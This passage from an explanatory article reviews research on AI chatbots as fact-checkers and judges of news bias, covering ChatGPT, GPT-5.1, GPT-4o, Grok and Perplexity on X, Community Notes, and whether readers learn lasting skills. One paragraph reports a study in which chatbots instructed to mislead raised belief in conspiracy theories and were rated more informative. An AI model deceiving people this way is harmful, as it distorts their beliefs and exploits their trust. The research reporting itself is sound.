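ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but of the 20 true ones it confirmed only 3, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. Human fact-checks had worked almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, though it was unsure about only two of those.

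People who chose to see ChatGPT's answer were also more likely to believe false headlines than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called them false. DeVerna and colleagues point out that participants may have opened answers for headlines they already found believable, so this result doesn't show that the answers misled them.

### Readers follow wrong verdicts too

Newer chatbots are right more often, and people shift their judgments toward the chatbot's. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, question a chatbot about each one, and then rate the headline again. The chatbot, GPT-5.1 with web search, had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, which used different news outlets and had instructions to reflect different politics. It was right 80 to 91 percent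 of the time, depending on the version and the type of headline.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a right one did good. That makes it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. Let $a$ be the share of its verdicts that are right, $g$ the average improvement after a right verdict and $h$ the average damage after a wrong one. Leaving aside "unverifiable" answers, the chatbot helps on average if

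$$a\,g > (1-a)\,h, \quad \text{or} \quad a > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

With the first study's figures, the threshold is 0.96 / (0.93 + 0.96), or about 51 percent, for true headlines and about 37 percent for false ones. GPT-5.1 was far above both. ChatGPT 3.5 gave a definite verdict on seven true headlines and got three right, or 43 percent. This comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things, but it suggests that the chatbots improved more than the readers did.

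These effects are probably somewhat overstated. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from people reconsidering on their own. The false headlines also came from fact-checking sites, and both versions of the chatbot had to consult such sites when they could, so they were often looking up an answer that a person had already published.

The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was that true headlines favouring the other side gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed to be on that side. But in the second study, where people could choose a version, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning version was slightly less accurate, so choosing a chatbot that shares one's politics can mean using a less accurate one.

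Telling readers that AI was involved in a fact-check doesn't make them much more cautious. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew about the AI.

A chatbot told to mislead can be just as convincing as an accurate one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the misleading models as more informative and came away trusting AI more. An instruction to give only accurate information made the misleading models much less effective,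 and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Few newspaper readers will meet a chatbot told to deceive them, but finding an explanation convincing is still little evidence that it is right.

### When the verdict is about lean

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tested a task much closer to judging slant. In August 2024 they recruited 124 Americans online and gave each three short extracts about the same event, without naming the outlets. The extracts came from outlets that AllSides, a website that rates media bias, places on the left, in the centre and on the right. Participants labelled each extract left, centre or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Then they saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and answered again. Half got a one-sentence explanation and half got three bullet points.

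The reference label for each extract was its outlet's AllSides rating. GPT-4o matched it on 49 percent of the extracts in the experiment.

| | Participants matching the reference label before | After seeing GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o matched the label | 68% | 76% |
| GPT-4o didn't match | 26% | 18% |
| All extracts | 47% | 47% |

Participants changed 51 of their 372 answers, but the number matching the reference label stayed the same. Of the changed answers, 19 moved to the reference label, 19 moved away from it, and 13 went from one non-matching label to another.

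Confidence rose anyway, by 0.46 points when GPT-4o's answer matched the label and 0.45 when it didn't. Rereading may explain some of the increase, since no participant reread an extract without seeing GPT-4o's answer. Participants also agreed with one another more afterwards, with average agreement rising from 0.18 to 0.28, which could be mistaken for evidence that the tool was working.

Longer explanations were more persuasive. When participants at first disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its label 42 percent of the time after a three-bullet explanation and 15 percent of the time after a one-sentence explanation. GPT-4o's labels differed between the two versions for 8 of the 60 extracts, but when Wang and colleagues excluded those extracts, people who saw the longer explanations still changed their answers more often.

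An outlet's rating doesn't necessarily fit each of its articles, since a conservative paper can print a neutral report. Still, two trained researchers who independently labelled the same 60 extracts matched the outlets' ratings on 90 and 82 percent of them. They may have had an advantage if they knew that a third of the extracts came from each side, but the extracts evidently contained clues that GPT-4o and most participants missed.

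GPT-4o also had little text to judge, because the extracts averaged only 77 words. It matched 62 percent of the labels on full articles from an older collection. A current model with the full text would probably do better, and readers who followed it would then judge news more accurately on average, though they would probably still follow it when it was wrong.

One participant complained that the AI was "focusing on the policy being discussed, not how it is being discussed". This confusion between subject and framing also affects some human codebooks. Wang and colleagues also mention earlier tools that highlight biased wording for readers. Highlighting would help with a verb like "gutted" but would leave the mildly worded deficit story almost unmarked.

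### "@grok is this true?"

On X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and get a public reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats, and both bots rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often.

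On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. A later version of the study has 188 posts, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) quotes its figures as 57.9 percent for Grok 3 and 59.3 percent among the fact-checkers. By that comparison, Grok 3 is about as good as a professional, but professionals agree so little on these posts that any single verdict deserves some doubt. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts they both rated and directly contradicted each other on 13.6 percent.

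Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which the bots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers revealed which bot had written the answer, responses to Grok divided along party lines, but responses to Perplexity didn't. Politics had only a small effect in the GPT-5.1 experiment. A likely reason for the difference is that Grok is a famous product of a company with a famous owner, while participants knew the GPT-5.1 chatbots only by the outlets they used.

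X also has a human system, Community Notes. Volunteers write notes on posts, and X displays a note only after raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, which takes time. Using data from spring 2025, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that Grok typically answered within three minutes of a request, while the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. But a typical Grok reply had only 44 views, so Grok mostly informs the person who asked. Its speed is also less useful when news is breaking. In *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, Chopra (2025) reports on a study that found Grok's answers about that conflict inaccurate and contradictory.

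Grok can tell a doubtful reader that a post is true. Community Notes can't, because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026, and only 3.3 percent carried a visible note. Where Grok gave a definite verdict, it judged 51.4 percent of the posts to be true. Some of those verdicts were surely wrong, although Perplexity agreed with 84 percent of a sample of them. If Grok was even roughly right, people who ask "is this true?" doubt accurate posts about as often as false ones, and fact-checkers who publish only debunkings don't address about half of those doubts.

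The same data show that a verdict of "true" can miss other problems with a post. Around 160 of the posts that Grok judged true carried a visible note, and 37.4 percent of those notes objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details rather than the main claim. A user who asked only whether such a post was true got no warning about these problems. Most users couldn't easily check the answer either, because only 30 percent of Grok's replies named a source or gave a link.

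The bots may also be drawing people away from Community Notes, the human system. Indicator, a news site, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which requests for notes, new notes and ratings all fell below their projected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Comparing against a projection can't rule out other causes for the drop, and Community Notes was already declining slowly.

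### What is left when the chatbot is gone

A correction can teach someone that one claim is false, but results so far are discouraging on whether it also teaches them to judge the next claim on their own.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, then judged new ones alone. Accuracy rose by 21 percent with the chatbot's help. By the fourth week, unaided accuracy was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. In an earlier experiment with 80 people, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), accuracy rose from about 60 to 90 percent during the conversation and returned to 60 percent on new items.

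The month-long study is small, and its phases used different items, so the last items may have been harder. It also makes the chatbot look more accurate than it is, because the researchers removed the 6 of 55 items that GPT-4o got wrong. Participants therefore practised with a chatbot that was nearly always right. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade people rather than teach them.

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot tutor that asks questions, with participants in the United States, India and Singapore, using real photographs with false captions. The chatbot, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, took people through five steps, such as comparing the caption with the picture and checking the source, before it gave a verdict. Other participants got only links to sources, a written explanation or no help.

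Only the tutor format clearly improved discernment, and the improvement was tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation. A random person from the tutored group would score better than a random person from the group without help about 53 percent of the time. A week later, no group had a significant advantage.

Jaidka and colleagues also argue that the benefit of the most interactive format faded most, because people came to trust the chatbot instead of learning its method. The pooled data support this only weakly. The tutored group's score fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the group without help, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Its initial gain had been about 0.07, so the drop is roughly what would happen if a small gain disappeared. The links and the written explanation had produced no clear gain in discernment, so there was little to fade. The results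 from India are more worrying, because the tutored group there declined about as much on claims the chatbot had never discussed, and by one measure the drop was considerably larger than the original gain.

### Teaching readers to compare sources

The reasons to rely on models are mostly practical. A chatbot can answer millions of people within minutes, keep answering follow-up questions, and fetch coverage from outlets that a reader would never open. The argument for teaching people to judge news themselves is that they can still use the skill when the chatbot is wrong, unavailable or biased toward agreeing with them.

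Professional fact-checkers practise lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. Jaidka and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that lessons in this method improve how people evaluate sources. But they also describe an hour of in-person media-literacy training in India that produced no measurable improvement, and they note that gains from such courses fade without reinforcement. It would therefore be unfair to criticise chatbots for effects that vanish in a week without acknowledging that the effects of lessons can fade too.

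In the tutoring experiment, all three formats made people less willing to share false claims, and plain links did so about as much as the chatbot (by 0.120 and 0.122 standard deviations). Showing people the sources seems to have been enough for that purpose.

Models also benefit from human work. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models, tested on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated, did better when given evidence selected in advance. On X, AI programs now speed up Community Notes by drafting some of them. The Columbia Journalism Review explains that the public sees a note only if human raters who usually disagree approve it. Indicator reports that AI drafted about 18 percent of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026, up from 11 percent in December.

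A newspaper reader can divide the work similarly by forming a view of the deficit story first, then asking the chatbot for other coverage of the vote instead of a verdict. When the two trained researchers in Wang and colleagues' study disagreed about an extract, reading other outlets' reports of the same event helped them decide whether its framing was biased. If the chatbot finds the closures story, the reader will learn about the two branches without relying on the model's opinion of either paper. But if it finds only another version of the deficit story, the reader will become more confident without being better informed.
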